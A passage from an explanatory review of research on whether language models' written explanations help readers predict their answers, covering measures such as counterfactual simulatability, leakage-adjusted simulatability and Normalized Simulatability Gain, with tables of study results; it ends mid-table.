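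Accuracy improved much less. The table shows results on MedCalc-Bench for the smallest model, from Nvidia, and for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

| Reasoning supplied | Nvidia's 1.5B model | GPT-OSS-20B | Average of all five readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% | 29% |
| Reader's own | 14% | 43% | 32% |
| From Nvidia's 1.5B model | 14% | 24% | 23% |
| From GPT-OSS-20B | 26% | 43% | 39% |
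| From QwQ-32B | 34% | 39% | 37% |
| Written jointly (best combination) | 39% | 41% | 40% |

Good reasoning greatly improved the weak model's accuracy, while the weak model's reasoning cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy almost in half. GPT-OSS-20B was most accurate when given no reasoning. Like the people in the 2023 study, it didn't reliably detect bad rationales.

Agreement can also be much higher than accuracy. Average accuracy was at most 40% for every kind of reasoning, so two readers who agreed 66% of the time must have agreed on a wrong answer in at least 26% of cases. Training can raise agreement without raising accuracy. After reinforcement learning on MedCalc-Bench, a small DeepSeek model wrote reasoning that led other models to agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. For a small Llama model, both measures improved.

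In this study, "generalize" means that an explanation works for other readers. The question stays the same, so a model can do well without applying the reasoning to anything new. Removing the stated answer doesn't fully prevent leakage. If the reasoning lists every term of a sum but omits the total, the reader only has to add them up. Four of the five models are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, so some of the agreement may come from what they have in common. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared between models could make an explanation seem better than it would be for people.

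They also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning from four of the setups. The participants tended to prefer reasoning that produced more agreement between models, but four setups are too few to establish a trend. The participants also rated only how clear the reasoning was and didn't use it to answer questions, mostly because they lacked the medical expertise, so the study measured plausibility rather than human utility.

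### Explanations as worked examples

An explanation in a worked example in the prompt can also help a model answer a different question. This is closer to a similar-reasoning question, although the examples and the new question may have little in common beyond the type of task. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, gave models six worked examples with or without explanations and then tested them on new questions. The study is from August 2026, but the models it used (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B) were all released in 2024.

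The explanations came from people, the answering model, or a separate model. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models. The models were given randomly chosen examples, except in the last column, where they had no examples and were told to think step by step.

| Task | Examples without explanations | With the model's own | With GPT-4o-mini's | With people's | No examples, step by step |
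|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 77.3% | 75.6% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 72.6% | 59.1% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | | 75.2% |
| True/false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | | 80.6% |
| Judging causes | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | | 64.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | | 80.9% |

Explanations made a large difference for sarcasm and logic but not for common-sense questions or sentence pairs. Some of the improvement may not come from the explanations' content. The prompts with explanations also told the model to write its own, and thinking step by step helped a lot on both the sarcasm and logic tasks, even without examples.

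To test whether the content mattered, Dhaini and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each one accompanied the wrong example. Shuffling one set of GPT-4o-mini's explanations lowered models' scores on the logic task by 18 points, from 92.6% to about 74.5%, close to the 73.2% they scored on the same examples without explanations. On this task, at least, the explanations seem to have helped because they matched their examples. Across all the tasks, shuffling lowered scores by 4 to 10 points, depending on who wrote the explanations. In one case, though, models did 6 points better on the sarcasm task after the researchers shuffled their own explanations.

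The models did better with explanations from GPT-4o-mini than with their own on four of the six tasks, equally well on judging causes, and slightly worse on sentence pairs. Three of the four models didn't write these explanations, so faithfulness to a model's own reasoning can't be why they helped those three.

#### Counting the questions an explanation can answer

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether choosing more faithful explanations would improve results. One of their measures of faithfulness relies partly on new questions, but not in the way that Joshi and colleagues' scheme does. It comes from Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, who had a large model write questions based on an explanation. The model that had written the explanation then judged whether each question could be answered from it:

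score = questions judged answerable ÷ all questions

Dhaini and colleagues had the same model write an explanation, write at least five questions that the explanation could answer, and then, in separate sessions, judge, yes or no, whether each question was answerable. The model never had to answer the questions, and nobody checked whether the explanation was true.

The rationale about Al Capone and the Harlem Renaissance has both dates wrong, but it would get full marks because it contains answers to "When did the Harlem Renaissance begin?" and "When was Al Capone born?" A rationale that a model made up after choosing its answer for some other reason could also get full marks. The score measures whether a text contains enough information to answer questions about itself, regardless of how the model reached its decision.

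Scores should be close to 1 because the questions come from the explanation, but the six models that Shailya and colleagues tested on medical questions scored 0.11 to 0.21 on one dataset and 0.15 to 0.51 on the other. Some of the explanations were irrelevant or incoherent, which might account for some low scores. The small models may also have misjudged what the explanations contained, or the larger model may have asked about things the explanations didn't cover, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

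In Dhaini and colleagues' study, this score makes up a third of the combined faithfulness measure. The other two parts test whether the model changes its answer when it is given an explanation rewritten to support a different answer, and whether it detects that information is missing after the researchers remove important words. A separate measure uses only a rewritten explanation.

Choosing the models' own explanations with the highest combined scores improved accuracy by an average of 1.0 percentage point over choosing at random. A 35-point improvement for Llama-70B on mathematics more than accounts for this gain, and the other 23 combinations of model and task lost about half a point on average. Choosing by the separate measure improved accuracy by an average of 0.9 points. Choosing the lowest-scoring explanations reduced accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the combined score and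 4.1 points for the separate measure. On the sarcasm task, however, choosing the explanations that scored lowest on the separate measure improved accuracy by 11 points.

The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations, roughly as often as they would if one of them were random. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if its combined score reached the 75th percentile. This should select about the top quarter, but so many explanations had the same score that it sometimes selected far more, including at least 63% of Mistral-7B's explanations of mathematics problems.

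It is also unclear what "faithful" could mean for these explanations. The researchers chose examples the model had answered incorrectly, then told it the right answer and had it write a new explanation. The explanations in the prompt therefore justified answers the model had not originally given.

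## Whether a model's own answers match its explanation

An evaluator can test an explanation by comparing the answers it implies for related questions with the answers the model gives. If the model got the original question wrong, many of the implied answers will be wrong too.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation gives an elephant's weight as 1 pound and a male macaque's as 20, so its answer is that the elephant could not easily win. The table shows what this explanation implies for four new questions. The tiger question is also from Chen and colleagues, and the other three are made up.

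| Kind of question | Question | Correct answer | Answer the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Would an elephant beat a male macaque with ease? | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual | Is a male macaque heavier than an elephant? | No | Yes |
| Similar-reasoning | Can an elephant defeat a tiger? | Yes | No |
| Similar-reasoning | Does a male macaque weigh less than 100 pounds? | Yes | Yes |

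Suppose the model answers no, yes, no and yes. Three of its four answers are wrong, but all four are what a reader of the explanation would expect. Now suppose another model gives the same explanation but answers all four questions correctly. The second model is more accurate about elephants, but its explanation predicts only one of its four answers, the one about the macaque's weight.

A model should give its original answer to a rephrased question, even if that answer was wrong, and the opposite answer to a yes/no counterfactual. The reader can make both predictions from the original answer alone, so a mismatch shows that the model's answers conflict, but a match is little evidence that the explanation was good. The reader needs the explanation to predict the answer to the tiger question, because that prediction depends on this model putting an elephant's weight at 1 pound. The last question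 is a weaker test, since any model with roughly accurate information about the size of macaques will give the expected answer.

Scoring against the model's own answers also avoids errors in StrategyQA's answer key. But the evaluator still needs to be sure that a rephrased question means the same as the original and that an opposite question really is its opposite.

### Counterfactual simulatability, step by step

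Chen and colleagues call their version of this test counterfactual simulatability. It has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It either reasons first and then answers, or answers first and then justifies the answer.
2. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read the question, answer and explanation, and write new questions that a reader should be able to predict the model's answers to. For StrategyQA, there are ten for each explanation.
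3. A reader sees the original question, the answer and the explanation, and infers how the model will answer each new question. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the reader marks the question as impossible to infer, and it drops out.
4. The model answers the new questions.
5. The evaluator compares the model's answers with the reader's inferences.

The score for a single explanation is its precision:

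precision = inferences that match the model's answers ÷ questions the reader could infer an answer to

In symbols, let *C\** be the set of questions that remain after step 3, *h*(*x′*) the reader's inference for question *x′*, and *o*(*x′*) the model's answer:

precision = (1 ÷ |*C\**|) × Σ 1[*h*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*)]

The bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A second score, generality, measures how varied the remaining questions are:

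generality = 1 − the average of α(*x′*, *x″*) over all pairs of different questions in *C\**

Here α is the similarity of two questions. Chen and colleagues measure it in three ways. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, the number of words the questions share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring words like "is" and "to".

### The sandwich in Casablanca

The BLT example illustrates both scores. GPT-4 had explained that the sandwich is hard to get because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. Chen and colleagues show three new questions based on this explanation. Two are "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?", and the third is whether cafés are easy to find there.

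A reader would infer a yes to the pork belly question, and to the pizza question too, because pepperoni usually contains pork. A reader can't infer an answer to the café question from the explanation, so that question isn't counted. GPT-4 answered no to the pork belly question, which doesn't match the reader's inference. If it answered yes to the pizza question, the explanation's precision on these questions would be one out of two, or 50%.

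The two remaining questions share two of their eight different words, "find" and "Casablanca", so their Jaccard similarity is 0.25 and the generality is 0.75. If the pizza question had asked about pork chops and otherwise matched the wording of the pork belly question, the two would have shared four of six words, and the generality would have been 0.33.

The mismatch doesn't show which of GPT-4's two answers was wrong. Some shops and restaurants in a city of several million people may well sell pork, in which case the original answer was wrong.

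### What Chen and colleagues found

The study first appeared in 2023 and was published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, so the models it tested are now several generations old. Besides StrategyQA, Chen and colleagues used a set of online posts with two replies each and had the model pick the reply that people preferred.

| Model | Explanation | Precision on StrategyQA | Precision on choosing replies |
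|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before the answer | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | After the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Before the answer | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | After the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

These figures are the same in both versions of the paper. When readers could infer an answer on StrategyQA, they were wrong about a fifth of the time, compared with half the time if they had guessed. Precision doesn't measure how much the explanation helped, since readers might have predicted many of the answers without it.

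Chen and colleagues expected explanations written before the answer to be more precise, because the model's answer then builds on them. They found no clear difference. They write that reasoning first was 1.2 points better on StrategyQA and 1.3 points worse on choosing replies, but their table shows it was worse on StrategyQA and better on choosing replies.

The published version adds a comparison with people. Annotators explained their own answers and then answered new questions. Their explanations had a precision of 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same examples, so a higher score is possible. However, people may remember what they wrote and try to stick to it, while GPT-4 presumably answered each new question without access to its earlier explanation.

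To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. A score below 50% makes sense because the model was arguing for things it didn't otherwise say. But this is an easy test, because the model was defending false answers, and an evaluator who only checked facts would have noticed the problem too.

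#### Plausible, accurate and predictable

Chen and colleagues also asked people how plausible the explanations were. For each question, they calculated the correlation between plausibility and precision across four explanations (one of each type from each model), then averaged the results. The average was 0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that training models to write explanations that people like may not make the models' behaviour easier to predict.

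The annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so noise in those ratings can't fully explain the result. Noise in the precision scores might explain more of it. Readers could infer an answer to only about six in ten of the new questions, so each explanation's precision score depended on about six answers, and changing one answer would move the score by about 17 points. The first version of the paper also ruled out noise in precision as an explanation, but the published version rules out only noise in plausibility.

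Models can be predictable without being accurate. Averaged over the four types of explanation, accuracy was higher on StrategyQA than on choosing replies (75.9% compared with 66.7%), but precision was lower (79.8% compared with 89.0%). Part of the gap in precision may come from the readers, who were people for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the replies.

Readers' mistakes also count against the explanation. If two readers infer opposite answers from the same explanation, at least one of them will be wrong about the model, even if the model is consistent. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was only 0.265 on choosing replies, compared with 0.504 on StrategyQA. GPT-4's agreement with people was similar, at 0.296 and 0.486, so Chen and colleagues used it in place of people on StrategyQA.

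### Does the explanation help people predict the model?

In the first version, Chen and colleagues warned that the results depend on which new questions the language models happen to write. Hong and Roth tested this in January 2026 by comparing seven sets of questions derived from StrategyQA. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B wrote three of the sets using Chen and colleagues' approach. Hong and Roth made the other four by editing the original questions in a particular way:

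| Edit | How they made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a condition | GPT-4 adds an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer | Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan *if sea level were 4,000 metres higher*? |
| Replacing a term | A dictionary database supplies a synonym or a broader term | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car* (instead of a car)? |
| Changing a quantity word | A word from a fixed scale replaces a stronger or weaker one | Do *some* (instead of all) birds fly? |
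| Adding context | One or two of StrategyQA's supporting facts go into the question | *Given that this animal is a large wild tiger*, is it a good pet? |

The first edit produces something like a changed-fact counterfactual. Replacing a term can produce a rephrase if the new term is a true synonym, but the models' answers changed after about 40% of these replacements. Some of those changes were probably reasonable, since a cheetah might outrun an ordinary car but not a sports car.

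In the first of the test's two phases, participants saw the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicted the model's answer to the new question. In the second, they also saw the model's explanation and predicted again. Chen and colleagues always gave readers the explanation, so only Hong and Roth's design can show whether predictions improve when the explanation is added.

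#### Human readers

Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers, with 100 questions of each kind. They had to choose yes or no every time.

| Question set | Right without the explanation | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3-70B | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed condition | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity word | 82% | 84% |
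| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of 2 points is about 14 extra correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Since everyone saw the explanation second, some people may have improved by thinking about the question again. The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

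The choice of questions affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without the explanation, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the question set. Many edited questions were so close to the original that participants expected the same answer, so the explanation could not help much.

The volunteers' written comments show how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer first predicted the model's answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer took this to mean that the model would treat police officers as being in danger, and switched to the wrong prediction.

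The result for GPT-4's questions is hard to reconcile with the earlier study. Chen and colleagues' annotators could infer an answer to 56% of the questions GPT-4 wrote. If they were right about 82% of those and guessed the rest, they would get about 68% right overall, not 47%. These annotators had passed a test and could ask for help, which may account for some of the difference. Hong and Roth's instructions may also have confused people, because they describe the explanation as the model's reasoning for the follow-up question, but it was written for the original one.

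#### Model readers

Hong and Roth repeated the test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as readers, and the gains looked much larger. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1. It made almost no difference whether the model being explained reasoned before or after answering.

Unlike the volunteers, the model readers could decline to predict, and Hong and Roth counted declining as a wrong answer. The table shows the results for questions written by GPT-4 and explanations that GPT-4 wrote before answering.

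| Reader | Explanation shown? | Questions it made a prediction for | Right, out of all questions | Right, when it made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 56.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 91.4% | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.8% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 91.9% | 80.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the gain came from declining less often. If both readers had been forced to answer every question, and had got half of the ones they declined right, the gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 7 instead of 15 for GPT-4.1. Those gains are still larger than the volunteers' gain. The models were also poor substitutes for the volunteers, agreeing with their yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

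Hong and Roth also measured how often the model readers predicted that the original answer would be repeated. The readers usually predicted this less often once they had the explanation, especially when the original answer was wrong. On questions written by language models, the rate for wrong answers that GPT-4 had explained fell by 20 to 30 points. Hong and Roth regard this as a correction, and call repeating a wrong answer clearly undesirable.

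The reader's task is to predict the model's answer, not to give the correct one. A model whose original answer is that elephants weigh 1 pound will probably get a rephrased question wrong too, so a reader who expects a wrong answer is predicting well. Predicting a different answer from the original is an improvement only if the model's answer also changes.

### When the model writes the change itself

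An evaluator can test a model's explanation without relying on a reader by having the model edit its own input so that its answer would change, then giving it the edited version as a new question. The edit amounts to a prediction of the model's own answer, and the prediction is wrong if the new answer isn't the one the edit was meant to produce.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. One of their examples is a school mathematics problem about a box of sweets:

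1. The box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight to 6 pounds, another 2 pounds of jelly beans make it 8, and gummy worms double it to 16. A Llama model correctly answered 16.
2. The researchers told the model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3.
3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22. The model answered 26.

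Starting with 3.5 pounds would have worked. The model made two mistakes, first writing a revised problem whose answer wasn't 25 and then getting that problem wrong. The first mistake was a failure to write the intended problem, not necessarily a failure to predict its own behaviour. The evidence about self-prediction would be clearer if the revised problem's answer were 25 and the model still gave a different one.

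Dehghanighobadi and colleagues call an edit valid if the model gives the intended answer to the edited input. Validity ranged from 0% to 13% on the mathematics problems, and was below 10% for six of the seven models. It ranged from 42% to 99% when the models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Changing a few words is enough to make a negative review positive, but editing a mathematics problem so that its answer is a particular number takes planning.

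The results also depended on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation. One Mistral model's validity on mathematics rose from 0% to 86% when it could. The conversation included the target number, so the model may simply have repeated it. A test of this kind should therefore present the edited question in a fresh conversation.

The researchers' main table mostly shows larger models doing better, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. When the models answered without the earlier conversation, the larger model did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons within the same family, and the smaller one in 5.

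Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a much clearer effect of model size. The study appeared in September 2026 but used older Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to reverse their own answers about film reviews and whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all models and tasks, success rates were about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in size.

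Kalyvas and colleagues tried three ways of requesting the edit. The table gives the average success rate over the twenty combinations of model and task.

| Request | Answer reversed |
|---|---|
| Edit the text to get the opposite answer | 61.8% |
| The same, with the earlier conversation in view | 65.4% |
| First list the words behind the answer, then change only those | 62.9% |

Listing the words first usually produced smaller edits that overlapped more with the passages people had marked as important. Kalyvas and colleagues state that listing the words made the edits less faithful, meaning less likely to reverse the answer. On average, this was true compared with keeping the conversation in view, but not compared with the plain request. In both comparisons, the edits looked more like human reasoning but were not much better at changing the model's answer.

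A model can pass this test even if its first answer was wrong. In one of the printed examples, the model has to decide whether "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. It answers yes, although the animal might not be a dog. It then changes "An animal" to "A cat" and answers no. This counts as a success because the edit reversed the answer.

Success may also require very little self-knowledge. If a model rewrites a scathing review as a glowing one, any competent reader would change their verdict, and Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts refer only to "the classifier", without telling the model that it will judge the new text itself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between making edits that reverse the model's answer and keeping those edits small. Unless asked to keep edits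 small, models make changes so large that they trivially reverse the answer and reveal little about where the decision boundary lies. Suppose a model predicts that a 45-year-old surgeon earns more than $50,000 a year. Changing the surgeon into an unemployed teenager will reverse the prediction, but it won't show whether the model was relying on age or occupation.

To find the smallest change that works, a model would have to predict its own answer to each possible edit. The researchers found that models don't do this unprompted, and that telling them to do it while reasoning didn't significantly improve the results.

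## How much an explanation adds to prediction

A reader who correctly predicts a model's answer after seeing its explanation may have been able to do so without it, either from the original answer or from knowing what most models would answer. In one test, Mayne and colleagues gave five language models GPT-5.2's answer to a question and had them predict its answer to a similar one. The models were right 72.5% of the time without GPT-5.2's explanation and 82.1% of the time with it. Simulation precision counts only predictions made with the explanation, so it would not show that the explanation added just 9.6 percentage points.

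### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and Bansal made this comparison in 2020, testing several kinds of explanation on people. They found clear evidence in very few cases that an explanation helped people predict the model's behavior. One case was LIME used with tables of data. LIME estimates how much each input feature affected a prediction. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

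Hase and colleagues applied the idea to written explanations later that year. Their reader, a small trained language model, predicts the explained model's answer to the original question, so an explanation could score well just by giving that answer away. Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), limits this effect:

1. The reader predicts the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
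2. An explanation scores 1 if the reader is right with both but wrong with the question alone, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. If the reader is right with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking.
4. The researchers average the scores of leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, then take the midpoint:

LAS = (average for leaking explanations + average for non-leaking explanations) ÷ 2

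Suppose that 80 out of 100 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 100%, while the other 20 don't leak and lower it from 70% to 60%. The average gain across all 100 is 22 points, but LAS is 10 because it gives the leaking and non-leaking groups equal weight.

The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On common-sense questions, the reader was right 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% of the time with human-written ones. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3, which is within the margin of error of zero, while the human-written ones had a LAS of 14.7.

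LAS doesn't fully remove the effect of leakage. A reader who can get the answer from the explanation alone will nearly always get it from the explanation and question together. The average for leaking explanations therefore mostly reflects how hard the questions were without the explanation.

Three of the researchers also took the reader's role on 600 items. Their scores for individual explanations correlated at 0.29 with the language model's, so the model was a rough substitute for a person. When crowd workers rated the explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

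### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues test whether explanations help readers predict a model's answers to new inputs. Readers see the model's original answer whether or not they get the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats that answer gives them no new information. GEN-U also compares readers with and without a rationale, but it scores their answers against the correct answers rather than the model's.

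Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of the 20 percentage points available, so NSG is 30%. The same 6 points would give an NSG of only 12% if readers had started at 50%. An NSG of 100% means every prediction was right with the explanation, and a negative NSG means readers did worse with it.

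NSG divides by the room for improvement, so it is unstable when readers start out very accurate. If their initial accuracy is 98%, one more correct prediction in 100 raises NSG by 50 points, and two fewer lower it by 100.

The score also depends on what readers see without the explanation. In a separate analysis of the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues hid the original answer as well. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, then scored highest, although it had scored lowest in the main test. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so seeing one answer helped readers predict the others, whatever the explanation contained.

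#### The models and questions

The study, run in January 2026, covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered yes/no questions or chose between two options, and explained its answers. The questions came from seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of original and new inputs from each.

Six of the datasets are tables covering heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving a company, income, and bank marketing. The researchers turned each row into a short description and paired it with rows that differed in at most two features. Because the paired rows were already in the dataset, they don't contain impossible combinations, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. For this dataset, the researchers paired scenarios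 that had the same types of people in different numbers.

One pair describes two female employees in entry-level sales jobs with low pay. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted whether each would leave soon:

| | Original employee | New employee |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's degree | Postgraduate degree |
| Time at the company | 0–2 years | 3–5 years |
| GPT-5.2's answer | Will leave | Will stay |
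| Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer | Will leave | Will leave |

The models' explanations, unlike their original answers, suggest that they would disagree about the new employee. GPT-5.2 had named the short time at the company as the strongest risk, while Claude had emphasised low pay and a junior job for someone of her age and education. With these explanations, all five readers predicted both models' answers correctly.

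#### What the explanations added

Every model's explanations helped readers on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%:

| Model explained | Readers right without explanation | Readers right with it | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
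| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Larger Qwen 3 models generally had higher scores, but size made no clear difference among the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Longer reasoning made no difference for GPT-5.2 and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly.

NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where the explanations of all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made readers less accurate. Two models tested on questions about social stereotypes also had low NSG, at 2.9% and 9.4%. For Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the new inputs could differ in more features.

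The gain also depends on the reader. Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%. Gemini, the stronger reader, also gained less as a share of its room for improvement, about 23% compared with 34%. Readers stronger than any in the study might therefore gain even less.

Part of the gain came from readers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as the explanation correcting a bias in the reader. But an explanation that gives reasons for the original answer could also lead a reader to predict that answer again, even if it contains nothing specific about how the model decides.

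The published figures are consistent with this possibility. Qwen3-32B's false alarms fell by 18.4 points, but its overall accuracy rose by only 11.9 points. If the explained models kept their original answer on more than about 65% of the pairs, Qwen3-32B must have become less accurate on the pairs where the answer changed. Reporting the gain separately for changed and unchanged answers would show whether this happened.

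#### Explanations that misled every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predict wrongly after seeing it. The rate of such explanations was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these readers may also have predicted wrongly before seeing the explanation, so it didn't necessarily cause all the errors.

In one example, a car carrying four men was heading for a barrier, and swerving would have hit women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 let the men die, but it swerved when the genders were swapped. It explained its first choice by saying that swerving would deliberately send the car into pedestrians and that staying on course is generally preferable. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices. The paper's main text attributes the principle of "not taking active measures" to GPT-5.2, but in the full transcripts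 it comes from Claude's explanation.

Although this example involves a social bias, the study found little sign that misleading explanations usually hide one. In the income dataset, explanations were about as likely to mislead every reader when race, sex or age changed as when it didn't. In the breast cancer dataset, radiation therapy had the largest effect, with explanations 1.83 times as likely to mislead every reader when this feature changed.

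### When the model's answers vary by chance

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same question. If it says yes 90% of the time, even a reader who knows this can predict its answer correctly only 90% of the time on average. NSG counts the other 10% as errors that a better explanation could have prevented.

To estimate how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the new questions many times. They then calculated the score of an ideal reader who predicts each model's most common answer to each question.

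| Model | NSG | NSG of the ideal reader | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

The last column is the first score divided by the second. The two models have almost equal NSG scores, but Qwen's explanations achieved a larger share of the gain that was possible given how much its answers varied. For both models, most of the missing gain is due to something other than variation in the answers.

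The ideal reader accounts for chance only in the answers to the new questions, but chance also affects the original answer. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease in 20% of its attempts, and the evaluator records one of these. The model will then explain an answer it rarely gives, and its explanation may lead the reader to expect the same answer for a similar patient. An evaluator could catch this by asking the original question several times too.

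A model could also explain its choice as arbitrary. In one Moral Machines dilemma with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it chose "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that was true, the explanation was honest, but it gave readers no way to predict the next choice. To test such a claim, an evaluator would have to repeat the question and see whether the answers varied. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their single-answer test can't do this.

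### Whether the benefit is specific to the model

An explanation might help a reader predict a model's answers because it contains useful information about the model or about the subject. For example, an explanation of why short tenure makes employees leave could help a reader predict the answers of many models.

To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same original answer but belonged to another family. They used the top three models in each family and excluded readers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation.

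| Family of the model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another family's | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the margins of error exclude zero. In the employee example, swapping GPT-5.2's and Claude's explanations made all five readers wrong about both models.

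However, that example isn't typical. An explanation from another model family usually provided around 90% of the benefit. The differences are also smaller when measured in accuracy instead of NSG. Readers started at about 72% accuracy, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG is only about 0.5 to 1.2 points in accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, meaning knowledge that an outside observer can't get from the models' inputs and outputs. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't reason before answering, and in GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off, so it doesn't come only from models having access to their own written reasoning.

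But the test puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because that model explains its own answer, not the other model's, and the two models only have to agree on one question. An outside model that had been shown 20 of GPT-5.2's decisions about employees might detect that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to tenure. If an explanation based on those decisions helped readers as much as GPT-5.2's own, the case for privileged knowledge would be weaker.

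#### Reasoning and highlighted evidence

In June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reached a similar result with a different kind of question. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, some of which had no answer in the passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

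The study compares the models' own written explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most affected the answer. A program finds these parts by changing pieces of the passage and measuring how the output changes. The researchers then put the results into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the evidence.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
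|---|---|---|---|
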